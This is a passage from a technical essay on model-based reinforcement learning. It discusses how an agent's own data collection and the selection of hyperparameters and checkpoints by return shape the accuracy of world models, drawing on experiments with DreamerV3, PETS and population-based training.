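The errors described so far came from calculations about boxes, rooms and straight lines. Nobody can do such calculations for a large network, but an experimenter can separate data collection from learning by having one agent gather experience, training a second agent on the same experience, and comparing the two. If the second agent does worse, the data must have suited the first agent in some way that doesn't depend on the amount of data.

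### Two learners, one stream of experience

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) adapts a 1963 psychology experiment to agents that play Atari games. In the original experiment, Held and Hein coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where the pair went, and only that one learned to see properly. In the Atari version, an active agent plays and learns from its replay buffer. A passive agent starts from different random weights and trains on the same batches in the same order, but contributes no data. Instead of a world model, each agent has a network that estimates the return of every available action, and the agent nearly always picks the action with the highest estimate.

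The passive agent generally failed to learn what the active one learned. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states in the data, on average over 57 games. Their networks' value estimates tended to be similar for the actions the active agent usually took, and less similar for the others. In about 12 of the games, the passive network strongly overestimated the value of some actions, and the overestimates grew during training.

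The training target was one possible cause of the passive agent's failure, because it contains the network's own estimate of later returns and can therefore amplify a mistake. Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent the active agent's targets instead. The excess overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games. It did much better when it learned to copy the active network's outputs, which include information about actions that the active agent seldom took. Wider networks also reduced the gap between the agents, at least on a simple balancing task.

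A harsher version of the experiment started the passive agent with a copy of a trained agent's weights. The original was then frozen and continued to supply the data. The passive agent therefore began as good as the original, with the same policy that was generating its data. Its play still deteriorated rapidly in all but the easiest games. Small errors about rarely taken actions changed its choices, and it had no way to find out that the new choices were bad.

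### DreamerV3 on another agent's data

These agents' errors all concern the value of actions. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, repeated the experiment with DreamerV3, whose policy learns inside a world model. They used 31 tasks: 18 with simulated bodies, eight with a robot arm and five small arcade games. There were three kinds of agent:

- The *Active* agent trains in the usual way on data that it gathers itself.
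- The *Passive* agent has the Active agent's final buffer from the start and draws its own random batches from it.
- The *Tandem* agent trains on the Active agent's batches in their original order. Only its initial weights differ.

All three pursue the same reward. Each run lasted a million steps, and most results are averages over three seeds. Every 5,000 steps, Chen and colleagues ran the current policy for four test episodes and recorded the score and the world model's loss on those episodes.

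The clearest example is a maze in which the agent moves a ball from the top left to a goal at the bottom right. Only the Active agent solved it. Chen and colleagues counted how often each cell on each agent's final path appeared in the buffer. The median was 650 visits for the Active agent, 54.5 for the Passive agent and 37 for the Tandem agent. All three had trained on data from the same buffer, so the differences come from where each agent went. The two offline agents, Passive and Tandem, went through cells with far less data, and the model loss was high on parts of their paths.

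Chen and colleagues attribute this to how the policy trains. It learns only from imagined rollouts, so it tends to steer toward places that look better in the model than they are. The Active agent visits those places and stores what happens, which corrects the model where the policy was about to rely on it. An offline agent's policy also steers toward such places, but its model is never trained on what happens there. In one test episode, the Passive agent's model reconstructed the ball near the goal when it was actually far away, in a part of the maze that was new to the model. But the agent had already been heading the wrong way just before it entered unfamiliar cells, while the model's loss was still low.

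On many of the other tasks, too, Tandem agents generally scored below the Active agents and had a much higher model loss on their test episodes. Passive agents had one advantage, since the buffer gave them successful episodes from the beginning. In a task that used camera images to make a four-legged robot run, for example, they improved faster at first. But their scores varied more and sometimes fell later. In two robot-arm tasks, the score fell as the model's loss rose, which Chen and colleagues attribute to overfitting to a fixed buffer.

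They also compared the critic's estimate at the start of an episode with the return that followed. The critics of Passive and Tandem agents consistently predicted high returns for episodes that ended with low ones. An offline agent therefore keeps optimistic errors that an online agent would soon discover. The errors that remain in the online agent are pessimistic, because of the hot stove effect.

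### When the agents share a world model

The offline agents differ from the Active agent in both their model and their policy. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues gave some Tandem agents a copy of the Active agent's world model at every training step, so that only the policies differed. These agents did almost as well as the Active agent on a hopping task, but still did much worse on a task with the four-legged robot. Other Passive agents trained a new policy inside a frozen copy of the Active agent's finished world model. They also did worse than the Active agent, by amounts that varied with the task.

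The frozen-model runs give the clearest evidence of how a policy's data shape a model. The model had been good enough for the policy trained alongside it, but a new policy with the same reward and the same model did worse. This is probably because the model was accurate in the states the old policy visited and less accurate in nearby states, where the new policy went. Chen and colleagues add that a model that keeps learning online can help even a policy that gathers none of the data, since the Tandem agents with the up-to-date copy improved to varying degrees and the Passive agents with the frozen copy didn't.

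A small difference in initial weights can make the two agents learn differently. A Tandem agent with exactly the Active agent's initial weights would repeat its training. When Chen and colleagues mixed in a small share of other random weights, the two agents' scores eventually differed widely, though they tried this with only one seed. So the Active agent's data fit one particular learner more closely than they fit the task or the reward.

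### Expert, exploratory and mixed data

If data fit the agent that gathered them, data from a highly skilled agent might train other agents poorly. Chen and colleagues tested this by splitting the Active agent's buffer into a first half, which they treated as suboptimal data, and a second half from the more skilful policy, which they treated as expert data. A third set of equal size mixed the two. Passive agents trained only on the expert half did worse than those trained on the ordinary buffer, and their model loss was much larger and tended to grow during training. Mixed data generally gave better results than either half alone, but in the maze the suboptimal half did better than the mixture late in training. The Active agent had solved the maze early, so the second half of its buffer was mostly repetition.

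Next, they changed the collector's reward. Some Active agents ran two policies. One gathered all the data and was rewarded for visiting places where a group of learned predictors disagreed, a method called Plan2Explore. The other learned the task in imagination and acted only in tests. The broad coverage of the exploratory data made up for the lack of self-correction in Passive agents trained on them. These Passive agents generally outscored the Active agents that had gathered the data, and on some tasks they matched an Active agent that had collected data for the task itself.

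On hard tasks, however, such as running on four legs or picking up and placing an object, agents with purely exploratory data did far worse than an Active agent with the task reward, because much of their data was irrelevant to the task. A weighted sum of the exploration and task rewards could do better, but the best weight on exploration was 0.5 for the running robot and 0.9 for the maze and the pick-and-place task, so a designer would have to search for it each time. Chen and colleagues recommend adding exploratory data to large robot datasets, which now consist mainly of expert demonstrations.

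### How much experience of its own an agent needs

The other remedy is to let the offline agent collect a little data of its own. In one set of runs, the Passive agent acted for 2,000 steps at regular intervals and added the results to its buffer. When the added data came to 10% of the original buffer, the agents largely matched the Active agents' scores, and the model's loss on their test episodes fell markedly. With 1%, training fluctuated, and on a few tasks the agents did worse than with no data of their own. Ostrovski and colleagues found that Atari agents needed similar amounts. The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's training data were its own, and vanished at 50%.

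Chen and colleagues also tried an adaptive rule. Every 5,000 steps they computed

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{model loss on the agent's test episodes}}{\text{model loss on episodes from the buffer}}$$

and let the agent gather another 2,000 steps if the ratio exceeded 1.35. This gave similar scores to the 10% schedule, with self-gathered data averaging 5.67% of the buffer over the 31 tasks. The amount varied a great deal. A road-crossing game needed none, while one task of reaching for a target from camera images needed 20%.

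The 5.67% figure does not include the test episodes. Running four of them every 5,000 steps adds up to 800 episodes in a run, or about 400,000 steps if an episode lasts 500. The agent discards all of these steps. Chen and colleagues note that tests could be run less often, and that a measure requiring no test episodes would be better still.

These runs are the best evidence that reward's influence on data collection helps the model as well as harming it. The policy that reward shapes collects too little of some kinds of experience, but it also collects data that corrects the model where the policy goes, and a modest amount of that data is enough to restore performance. Some of the gain may come simply from having fresh data, but the Tandem agents also had fresh data, collected by another agent, and still performed poorly. However, the corrections are local, and neither the scores nor the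 losses on the agent's own test episodes can show whether the model improved anywhere else.

Self-correction can also fail in the states the policy seeks out. In *When the World Model Lies*, Khassanov (2026) trained DreamerV3 online to control a four-legged robot in a maze with very sparse rewards. After 500,000 steps, reward averaged 1.50 in imagination and 0.030 in replayed experience, while the test return stayed below 0.05 (all averages over five seeds). Imagined reward was also 50 times replayed reward after 100,000 steps (0.10 against 0.002), so another 400,000 steps of the agent's own experience did not reduce the ratio. With a dense reward, which gives feedback along the way, the difference between imagined and replayed reward stayed below 0.05.

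One possible explanation is that the imagined robot reaches places that the real one never does. The policy would then be drawn to the model's errors there, and the real robot would collect no data to correct them. The result comes from a single-author preprint, and the ratio is a rough measure because replayed rewards partly reflect older policies.

*Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) examined methods that supplement real experience with rollouts from a learned model. These methods do well on one standard set of control tasks. On most tasks in a second set, which is similar and uses the same physics software, adding the rollouts made performance significantly worse. Whatever the cause, having real experience was not enough to make the rollouts useful on those tasks.

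### Whose path the loss measures

The higher model loss of the offline agents may look like proof that they have worse models. But Chen and colleagues measured each agent's model on that agent's own path, so the test differed as well as the model. Write $\mu_A$ and $\mu_P$ for the mixes of states and actions on the Active and Passive agents' paths, and $\phi_A$ and $\phi_P$ for their models. In the notation used earlier, the gap is

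$$\mathrm{err}_{\mu_P}(\phi_P)-\mathrm{err}_{\mu_A}(\phi_A)=\big[\mathrm{err}_{\mu_P}(\phi_P)-\mathrm{err}_{\mu_A}(\phi_P)\big]+\big[\mathrm{err}_{\mu_A}(\phi_P)-\mathrm{err}_{\mu_A}(\phi_A)\big].$$

The first bracket is the difference in one model's loss between the two paths, and the second is the difference between the two models' losses on the same path. Suppose both agents have the same model, with an error of 0.1 in familiar places and 2 in unfamiliar ones. If the Active agent spends 2% of its time in unfamiliar places and the Passive agent spends 40%, their losses are 0.138 and 0.86. The Passive agent's loss is about six times as large, even though the second bracket is zero because the models are identical.

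A low model loss can also be misleading. In the road-crossing game, some agents played badly but still had a low loss, because an agent that gets hit by a car goes straight back to the familiar starting point.

The more basic limit is that all the agents on a task had the same reward, except in the runs with an exploration reward. So although the experiments show that it matters a great deal whether a model's data come from the policy that uses the model, they don't show how much a different reward would have changed the model.

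### Models compared on the same test data

Newer studies address that question more directly by changing the collector and holding the test fixed. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a video-predicting world model, built largely like Dreamer 4, on 200 tasks. They then finetuned it on ten of those tasks and ten new ones, with 50 episodes per task, changing only who gathered the episodes. The table shows how much better the model's predictions on the new tasks were, in decibels, than repeating the last frame. A gain of three decibels means half the squared error.

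| Who gathered the data | Tested on expert episodes | Tested on human play |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acting (all actions zero) | −0.09 | 1.41 |
| Random actions | 1.74 | 3.59 |
| Expert policy | 2.64 | 3.04 |
| Curiosity-driven planner | 2.66 | 3.35 |
| Human play | 2.20 | 5.58 |

An expert policy has learned from the task's reward, while a random policy ignores it. On expert episodes, the model trained on random data had roughly 23% more squared error than the model trained on expert data. On human play, the expert-data model had roughly 14% more squared error than the random-data model. So whether reward-driven collection made the model more or less accurate depended on which episodes it was tested on, as with the two household robots. A model trained on human play was nearly as accurate as the expert-data model on expert episodes and much more accurate on human play.

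These differences are all small compared with the benefit of having relevant data at all. Before finetuning, the scores were about −14 and −11 decibels. Each collector also has only one figure, with no spread between repeated runs, so the smaller gaps could be chance. Better prediction didn't always improve control. When Hansen and Wang used the models for planning, finetuning on random data reduced the average task score from 0.276 to 0.228, even though it had greatly improved the predictions.

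Neither of those test sets is independent of the collectors. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (Bateman, Yin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using Four Rooms, a grid world small enough to test a model on every action in every state. It compares identical models trained on data from three policies that had learned to reach a goal and from one that acted at random. The random data gave the most accurate models, and models trained on the goal-directed data needed much more of it. But the random agent also began its episodes at random places, and it lost most of its advantage when it had to start from a fixed place. Much of the benefit therefore came from the varied starting points rather than from ignoring the reward.

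They trace the weakness of expert data to its lack of variety. Suppose two actions in some state always lead to two different next states. If the policy picks each half the time, a model that ignores the action has a loss $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats per step higher than one that uses it. If an expert picks the first action 99% of the time, the difference is only 0.056 nats, so training does little to make the model use the action. Bateman and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the mutual information between action and next state limits how much the action can improve the model's predictions. But both sides of their inequality refer to the same states and the same policy, so the theorem doesn't rule out a model generalising correctly to actions that the expert never took.

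In practice the models didn't generalise well. In a second environment, the model predicted video of a robot arm pushing a T-shaped block. It was tested on how much of the arm's true outline its predictions recovered in episodes where a weak imitator of the expert controlled the arm.

| Training data | Share of arm recovered |
|---|---|
| 3,000 expert episodes | 0.267 |
| 300,000 expert episodes | 0.275 |
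| 3,000 expert + 500 with a curiosity reward | 0.222 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 with a reward for diverse skills | 0.233 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 with a reward for informative actions | 0.485 |

A hundred times as much expert data made no clear difference (the margins of error are about 0.01), but 500 episodes collected with the right reward nearly doubled the score. The last three rows differ only in the reward used to collect the extra data, so they are the most direct measurement here of how a collector's reward changes what a model can predict, and the effect is large.

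This result is also specific to the arm. For the block, the extra expert data did help, raising the share recovered from 0.322 to 0.400, about as much as the 500 informative episodes did. In another test, a policy with roughly the opposite reward pushed the block away from its goal, and the share recovered for the block was 0.282 with the 300,000 expert episodes and 0.201 with the informative ones.

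*WorldLLM* (2025) reports a similar comparison for a language model that uses written hypotheses to predict the results of actions. The study compared three exploration rewards for collecting evidence and tested the resulting models on the same test set. One reward did about as well as hand-designed ideal collectors, and another did poorly. In both this study and the block-pushing one, the rewards were designed to improve the model, whereas a task reward affects the model as a by-product.

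### A direct test

The evidence still lacks a comparison of identical world models trained on data from agents pursuing different tasks. Such an experiment would need one environment and two tasks that take agents to different places, such as cleaning floors and tending plants. Several agents would learn each task with the same architecture, exploration noise and number of steps. Experimenters would then train a fresh world model on each agent's replay buffer, with no policy and no reward-prediction head, so that reward could affect the model only through the data. An agent that acts at random would provide a baseline.

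The experimenters would test every model on the same data, and neither reward should influence what that data contains. In a simulator, they can collect it by placing the robot in states drawn evenly from the whole environment and trying all kinds of action. The test should compare predicted images or positions with the real ones. DreamerV3's dynamics loss would be a poor score because it depends on each model's encoding of the images. The experimenters should also report the results for each place separately, because one model's advantage on carpets and the other's on taps could cancel out in the average.

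Repeated runs matter because two agents with the same reward can take quite different routes, as the Tandem agents did. If the error varies between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, and there are $n$ seeds for each reward, the difference between the two average errors has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. With three seeds that is $0.82\sigma$, so a difference would have to be about $1.6\sigma$, or two standard errors, to be distinguishable from variation between seeds. With ten seeds, the threshold would be about $0.9\sigma$.

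Repeating the test under other conditions would show what causes the effect. If a larger network closes the gap, the models lacked capacity. If longer runs with the same policies close it, the models had too little data. If it closes only when the agents explore more, the data covered too little of the environment.

Much of the material already exists. Chen and colleagues have maze buffers of a million steps each from three agents, which collected data for the task, for exploration, and for a mixture of the two. Their maps show that the task-driven agent kept to a few routes while the other two spread out. Training three identical models on these buffers and testing them at evenly spaced positions would give a first answer. The block-pushing experiment is even closer to a test with two opposed tasks, because the policy that pushes the block away is already trained. Bateman and colleagues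 used its episodes for testing, so the remaining step would be to train a model on them.

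## Choosing hyperparameters and checkpoints by return

Developers seldom use the first agent they train. They vary the hyperparameters (settings that ordinary training doesn't adjust, such as the size of a training step), repeat runs with new random seeds, and save checkpoints, copies of the networks' parameters at different moments. Then they keep whichever agent scores best. Reward can shape the world model through this selection even if every candidate trained on the same data.

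### How a score picks a set of beliefs

Random search is the simplest version. For the household robot it might go like this:

1. The developer draws 40 sets of hyperparameters at random, including the world model's step size and its weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.
2. Each of the 40 agents trains as usual, with the stop-gradient in place. Their world models come out different because the settings, the initial weights and the gathered experience all differ.
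3. The developer runs each agent for some test episodes and averages its return.
4. The developer keeps the agent with the highest average and deletes the rest.

If run $i$ has model parameters $\phi_i$ and measured return $R_i$, the surviving world model is

$$\phi_{\text{kept}}=\phi_{i^*},\qquad i^*=\arg\max_i R_i .$$

$\phi_{\text{kept}}$ depends on the return because $i^*$ does, even though no derivative of the return was used to update any of the $\phi_i$. If the developer had scored the same 40 robots on healthy plants instead of clean floors, they might have kept another robot, along with its beliefs about taps.

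How much of the winning model is kept depends on what the developer copies. A search for good settings often ends with a new training run using the best ones, which will repeat only the errors that those settings tend to cause. For example, strong weight decay might smooth away rare events in every run, whereas an error caused by the winning model's initial weights would disappear. Keeping a checkpoint preserves exactly what the winning model learned, including its errors. Population-based training repeatedly copies both weights and settings.

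### What one choice can do

Choosing one of $K$ candidates conveys at most $\log_2 K$ bits, or 6.6 bits for $K=100$. The choice can multiply the probability of any property by at most $K$, because the winner can have the property only if one of the candidates does. A single choice can therefore amplify errors that training already produces, but it can't create new ones. Suppose that one run in 100 ends with a particular false belief, and that this belief guarantees the top score. The best of 100 runs will then have it 63% of the time. If only one run in a million ends with the belief, the figure is 0.01%.

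Most errors affect the return only slightly. Let $Z$ be the return, measured in standard deviations from its mean across runs, and let $E$ be the error in some belief, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the two are jointly normal with correlation $r$, then

$$E=\mathbb{E}[E]+r\sigma Z+\text{noise},$$

where the noise is independent of the return. Keeping the run with the highest $Z$ leaves the noise at zero on average, so the expected error shifts by $r\sigma m_K$, where $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws.

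| Candidates $K$ | Bits, at most | $m_K$ | Shift in the error for $r=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.54 | 0.15σ |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 | 0.25σ |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.24 | 0.32σ |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 3.85 | 0.39σ |

After an agent opens the box 100 times, its estimate of the 20% chance of a reward has a standard error of 4 percentage points. With $r=0.1$, keeping the best of 100 agents would raise the average estimate from 20% to 21%. Keeping the best of 10,000 would raise it by only about another half a percentage point.

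A correlation of 0.1 is high for one belief among many. If the errors are independent, the squares of their correlations with the return can't add up to more than 1, so at most 100 of them can have a correlation of 0.1. If the return depended equally on 10,000 independent beliefs, no correlation could exceed 0.01, and choosing the best of 100 runs would shift each error by only 0.025σ. A single choice therefore noticeably affects only the few beliefs that matter most to the return.

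Noise in the test scores weakens the effect further. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (Smolyanskiy and Shock, 2026) found that returns in *LunarLander*, a simulated moon landing, varied between episodes with a standard deviation of about 80 to 120 points. An average over 20 episodes therefore has a standard error of roughly 18 to 27 points. If the true returns of the checkpoints vary by about as much, a belief error correlates about 30% less strongly with the measured return than with the true return.

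Smolyanskiy and Shock also measured how much luck raised the winner's score. They picked the best of 20 policy checkpoints on 100 episodes. It averaged 217 on those episodes and 190 on 100 new ones. For an agent without a world model, the average fell from 193 to 184. Luck with the test episodes inflates the winner's score, but it doesn't bias the world model's predictions in any particular direction, because it is unrelated to what the model has learned.

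### Population-based training repeats the choice

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard et al., 2017) introduced a method that chooses hyperparameters and checkpoints many times during training. Between 10 and 80 agents train in parallel. Every one to ten million steps, the program ranks them by their average score over the last ten episodes. In one version, the program replaces the weights and hyperparameters of each agent in the bottom 20% with those of a randomly chosen agent from the top 20%. It then typically multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2.

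In a test with 40 agents on each of 15 levels of a 3D game environment, the method's best agents averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for random search. In a smaller test with 20 agents on four levels, the average score was 68 when the program copied both weights and settings, 55 when it copied only weights, and 43 when it copied only settings. Random search averaged 58. These agents didn't use a world model to plan, but in agents that do, the copied weights include the world model. Jaderberg and colleagues also plotted family trees of their agents, which showed that all the final agents descended from a single initial one.

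The effect of one round follows from the normal distribution. The top 20% of agents lie on average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean and the bottom 20% lie 1.40 below it. Replacing the bottom group with copies of the top group therefore raises the mean return by

$$0.2\times(1.40+1.40)=0.56$$

standard deviations. A belief error with a correlation of 0.1 shifts by a tenth of that, or 0.056σ.

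The shifts from each round add up only under several assumptions. Copying only duplicates existing agents, so after one round the standard deviation of the returns falls from 1 to $\sqrt{1-0.56^2}\approx0.83$. Without new differences, a population of 40 could never get beyond its best initial member, which is on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. For the mean return to rise by 0.56 of the original standard deviation every round, the copies must keep their parents' advantage, and further training must restore the full spread between rounds. For the belief error to keep shifting at the same rate, its spread and its correlation with the return must also stay constant, and the prediction loss must not undo the shift. Under these assumptions, 60 rounds would raise the mean return by about 34 of the original standard deviations and shift the error by about 3.4σ.

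Ordinary training usually does undo part of the shift. Let $x_n$ be the accumulated shift after round $n$, and suppose that the prediction loss removes a fraction $c$ of it before the next round. Then

$$x_{n+1}=(1-c)\,x_n+0.056\,\sigma\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x_\infty=\frac{0.056\,\sigma}{c}.$$

With $c=0.5$ the shift settles at about 0.11σ, and with $c=0.1$ at 0.56σ. It can keep growing only if $c$ is close to zero, which happens where the policy gathers almost no data. An error about such a place can still affect the return, because it may be why the policy stays away. If staying away happens to raise the return, repeated selection will strengthen an error that experience never corrects.

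The assumption of a constant spread can fail badly. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) trained populations of 32 agents that had no world models, replacing the worst quarter with copies of the best quarter every million steps. On a two-legged walking task, the population's best agent scored 3,822 after 50 million steps, compared with 3,309 for the best of 32 independent runs. After a billion steps, and about 950 more rounds of selection, the population's best agent had reached only 3,870, while the best independent run scored 7,005.

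Doulazmi and colleagues attribute this partly to settings that raise the return early, such as a small step size, and partly to the loss of variety when the program keeps cloning the same agents. They also held all the settings fixed and copied only weights. This still beat independent runs on the walking and cheetah tasks, so selecting among weights can raise the return without any tuning. Their remedy divides the population into four groups that select at different intervals, from one million to 50 million steps, and exchange agents. It reached 9,545 on the walking task. A better selection method may therefore also shape a world model more strongly, since it keeps finding new differences to select.

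### Models with the same loss and different returns

If the prediction loss determined the return, choosing by return would simply favour accurate models. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested how closely loss and return are related in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They used PETS, an agent that learns a group of models and has no policy network. At each step, its planner simulates many action sequences in the models and draws new sequences similar to the best ones. It repeats this a few times, then takes the first action of the resulting sequence.

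Lambert and colleagues collected 1,000 models of cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole, and 2,400 models of the running half-cheetah. For each model, they compared the likelihood, or the probability it gave to recorded next states, with the planner's average reward over ten trials. On data from expert runs, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, though with a wide scatter. On data that covered the whole range of states and actions, they saw no clear trend. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the correlation was as low as 0.07 on half-cheetah.

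If the normal approximation held, a correlation of 0.07 would mean that the best of 100 models by reward had a likelihood only 0.18 standard deviations above average. This estimate is rough because the half-cheetah rewards had two peaks on the expert data. But with a correlation this weak, choosing models by return would do little to improve accuracy in general.

Choosing by return can also give a different checkpoint of the same run than choosing by validation loss (the loss on data held back from training). When Lambert and colleagues trained cartpole models on data covering all states, the reward peaked and the validation loss reached its minimum at very different times. In ordinary cartpole runs, the reward reached its maximum of 180 while the model's predictions were still improving, so from then on return could not be used to tell better models from worse ones.

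Lambert and colleagues then searched for a model that predicted well but controlled badly. They began with a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and changed only its output layer, about 1% of its parameters. They repeatedly tried a batch of variants and drew the next batch around the best ones. The search minimized reward, with a large penalty if the likelihood on the agent's own validation data fell. The reward dropped to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood rose slightly. In one example they plotted, the two models led to similar planned actions except at one moment, when a small difference in the prediction changed the plan.

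This shows that two models can be equally good by the loss and still differ by 78 points of reward, so choosing between them by return can matter a lot. But the experiment doesn't show what effect selection usually has. The search minimised reward, whereas developers try to maximise it, and a model that already earned 176 had only about 4 points left to gain. A developer choosing by real return would have rejected the sabotaged model. The experiment also doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such models, since the search found this one through many targeted comparisons.

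Lambert and colleagues also tried to narrow the gap between loss and reward. They multiplied each example's loss by

$$\omega=c\,e^{-d},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest point on an expert's trajectory and $c$ is a constant. This shifts the training distribution towards the states that matter for the task. Cartpole agents then did better with small datasets, but with large ones their results varied more. Training only on data very close to the expert's path reduced the reward, because the planner strays from the path and the model then predicts poorly. The method also requires someone to know the best path in advance. Weighting examples by their reward would avoid that requirement, but Lambert and colleagues expect that it would make the model accurate near the goal and neglect the way there.

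### Tuning a world-model agent by its return

Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tuned PETS by scoring each candidate on its average return over the last three trials. They cited Lambert's result as a reason to doubt the alternative, tuning by prediction error. PETS is a useful case because its only networks are the world models, so when population-based training copies an agent's weights, it copies only world models.

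The tuned agents' final return was 1.5 to 2 times as high as that of agents using settings chosen by human experts on the hopper task, and about 10 times as high on half-cheetah, though the gains were smaller on some other tasks. On half-cheetah, most of the settings tried for model training gave a return near zero, and a few gave enormous returns. The agents with enormous returns had learned to cartwheel, which was faster than running. Some became so fast that the simulator failed with a numerical overflow.

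Selection had thus favoured models that helped the planner exploit the simulator. A model that predicts impossible speeds may be accurate for the simulator but not for any actual machine. The agent earned what Zhang and colleagues call the final return in the simulator rather than in its learned model, but that return is only as realistic as the simulator.

Changing the settings during training often helped. Settings that ranked high after 33 or 100 trials often did not after 300, which suggests that an agent needs different settings at different stages. On both hopper and half-cheetah, population-based training found better agents during the search than random search did. Zhang and colleagues then applied the best schedules of settings to new runs. The changing schedules still did best on hopper, but on half-cheetah the fixed settings from random search did better. So part of the success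 on half-cheetah probably came from the weights and experience that the search had kept, rather than from the schedule.

In another comparison that supports this, Zhang and colleagues ran population-based training on half-cheetah with and without copying the winner's stored experience along with its weights. Without the stored experience, performance fell by 25% when they were tuning the planner and by 75% when they were tuning the model's training. Here reward shapes the model through both selection and data. Reward determines which agent is copied, and the copies then train on the experience that agent collected while seeking reward.

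In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues found that whether the agents with the highest returns had the more accurate models depended on the data used to evaluate them. They trained 40 half-cheetah agents that differed in how far ahead they planned, and compared the five with the highest return to the five with the lowest. On the data that each agent had recently gathered, the worst agents had the lower prediction loss, because their cheetahs kept falling over in the same way and there was little to predict. On trajectories from other agents with medium or high returns, the loss of the worst agents' models exploded, while that of the best agents' models stayed much lower. On trajectories with low returns, the two groups did about equally well.

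This is good evidence that selecting by return can favour broader accuracy than selecting by an agent's own prediction loss. The test favoured the best agents somewhat, because successful trajectories resemble their training data. But the best agents also matched the worst agents on low-return trajectories, the kind the worst agents had trained on most. A cheetah that runs has usually stumbled and walked first, and its model has learned from all three.

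### Checkpoint choice in recent work

The study by Smolyanskiy and Shock shows reward shaping a world model through model selection almost in isolation. They trained a Dreamer-style world model on 872 *LunarLander* episodes flown by human pilots, so an agent's pursuit of reward couldn't influence the training data. They used return to choose among the 100 checkpoints from each training run, having a planner fly 20 real episodes in the simulator with each one.

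The choice mattered a great deal. In one run, the smoothed return peaked at 153 about three-fifths of the way through training and later collapsed, while the validation loss kept improving. Five of eight runs with identical code but different seeds collapsed. With one seed, the run collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another. Among five runs that Smolyanskiy and Shock compared, the one with the worst late validation loss had by far the best return. A developer choosing by return would therefore have kept a model that predicted the pilots' data less well.

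They looked for a way to avoid flying the test episodes. Earlier versions of their paper had proposed a diagnostic based on how much of what the reward predictor depends on shows up in later observations. Its correlation with the return was −0.71 in the first run but reached +0.79 in other runs, and they withdrew the claim. They also screened 108 summaries of the model's behaviour on logged data, and none passed a test for chance findings. The best summary had a correlation of 0.82 with the outcome in the original runs but −0.17 and −0.09 in new ones, another winner's curse, caused by picking the best of 108 candidates.

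Their practical advice is to run a few real test episodes and select by return. But this can remove an error only if at least one candidate doesn't have it. In eight runs, every model predicted a reward of −7 to −10 instead of −100 when it imagined a crash 25 steps ahead, so choosing the best checkpoint didn't remove that error.

Other recent work makes similar choices:

- *RAP-WAM* (2026), on robot models that combine prediction with choosing actions, assigns a checkpoint to each of 42 tasks according to observed test results. The base checkpoint serves 14 tasks, and 16 others share the remaining 28. If every task chose from those 17 checkpoints, the choices could convey up to 172 bits in total. The paper notes that independent tests of the selection are still necessary.
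- *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (2026) selects planner settings separately for each of 52 checkpoints. Two checkpoints for making a simulated dog run, trained with different seeds, had mean returns of 599 and 830 with the same basic planning method. Differences of this size between seeds give selection plenty to work on.
- *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) screens checkpoints by the consistency of their predictions, and had more luck than the *LunarLander* study. With thresholds chosen on two or three tasks, its rule classified checkpoints for other tasks with a balanced accuracy of 0.90. But these checkpoints differed systematically in how they were trained, not just by chance, and planning success had determined the thresholds.

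The pressure to choose models by task performance may well grow. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making* (2026) criticises ranking video-generating world models by image quality, and calls it another case of the mismatch that Lambert described. Selecting by prediction error on held-out data would avoid favouring models for their effect on the return, but the *LunarLander* runs show that it may keep a model that is useless for control.

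### Real return and imagined return

Testing agents in the real world is slow, and with robots it can be dangerous. A developer might therefore rank agents by the return that their own world models predict, and doing so changes which errors remain after selection.

For example, a developer might have 100 agents whose estimates $q$ of the box's 20% chance of a reward vary with a standard deviation of 0.04. Each agent opens the box if $q$ is higher than a sure alternative, and otherwise takes the alternative. The developer keeps either the agent with the highest exact average return in reality, breaking ties at random, or the agent whose model predicts the highest return.

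| Value of the alternative | Average $q$ kept by real return | Average $q$ kept by imagined return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

Selecting by imagined return picks the most optimistic of the 100 agents in every case. The real return depends only on whether the agent makes the right choice. With an alternative of 0.19, opening the box is right, so the winner comes from the agents with $q$ above 0.19, whose estimates are slightly optimistic on average. With an alternative of 0.21, declining is right, so the winner comes from a group whose estimates are slightly pessimistic on average. With an alternative of 0.10, nearly all the agents open the box, so selecting by real return doesn't favour any particular estimate.

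If the agents face many such choices, selection by real return begins to favour accuracy. Suppose that the alternative $a$ varies evenly between 0 and 1, and write $p$ for the true probability. An agent chooses wrongly only when $a$ lies between $p$ and $q$, and each wrong choice costs it $|a-p|$. Its average loss is

$$\left|\int_p^q (a-p)\,da\right|=\frac{(q-p)^2}{2},$$

so the agent with the most accurate estimate has the highest real return. The pressure is weak, though. An estimate of 0.24 costs only 0.0008 per episode, while an average over 100 test episodes is uncertain by about 0.03.

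Choosing by real return can also favour a model with an error that compensates for another fault. Suppose the household robot's wheels slip near the stairs and its model doesn't account for this. A model that places the edge of the stairs 10 centimetres too close may keep the robot safer than one that places it correctly. The developer would have good reason to keep the first model, even though it is wrong about where the stairs begin.

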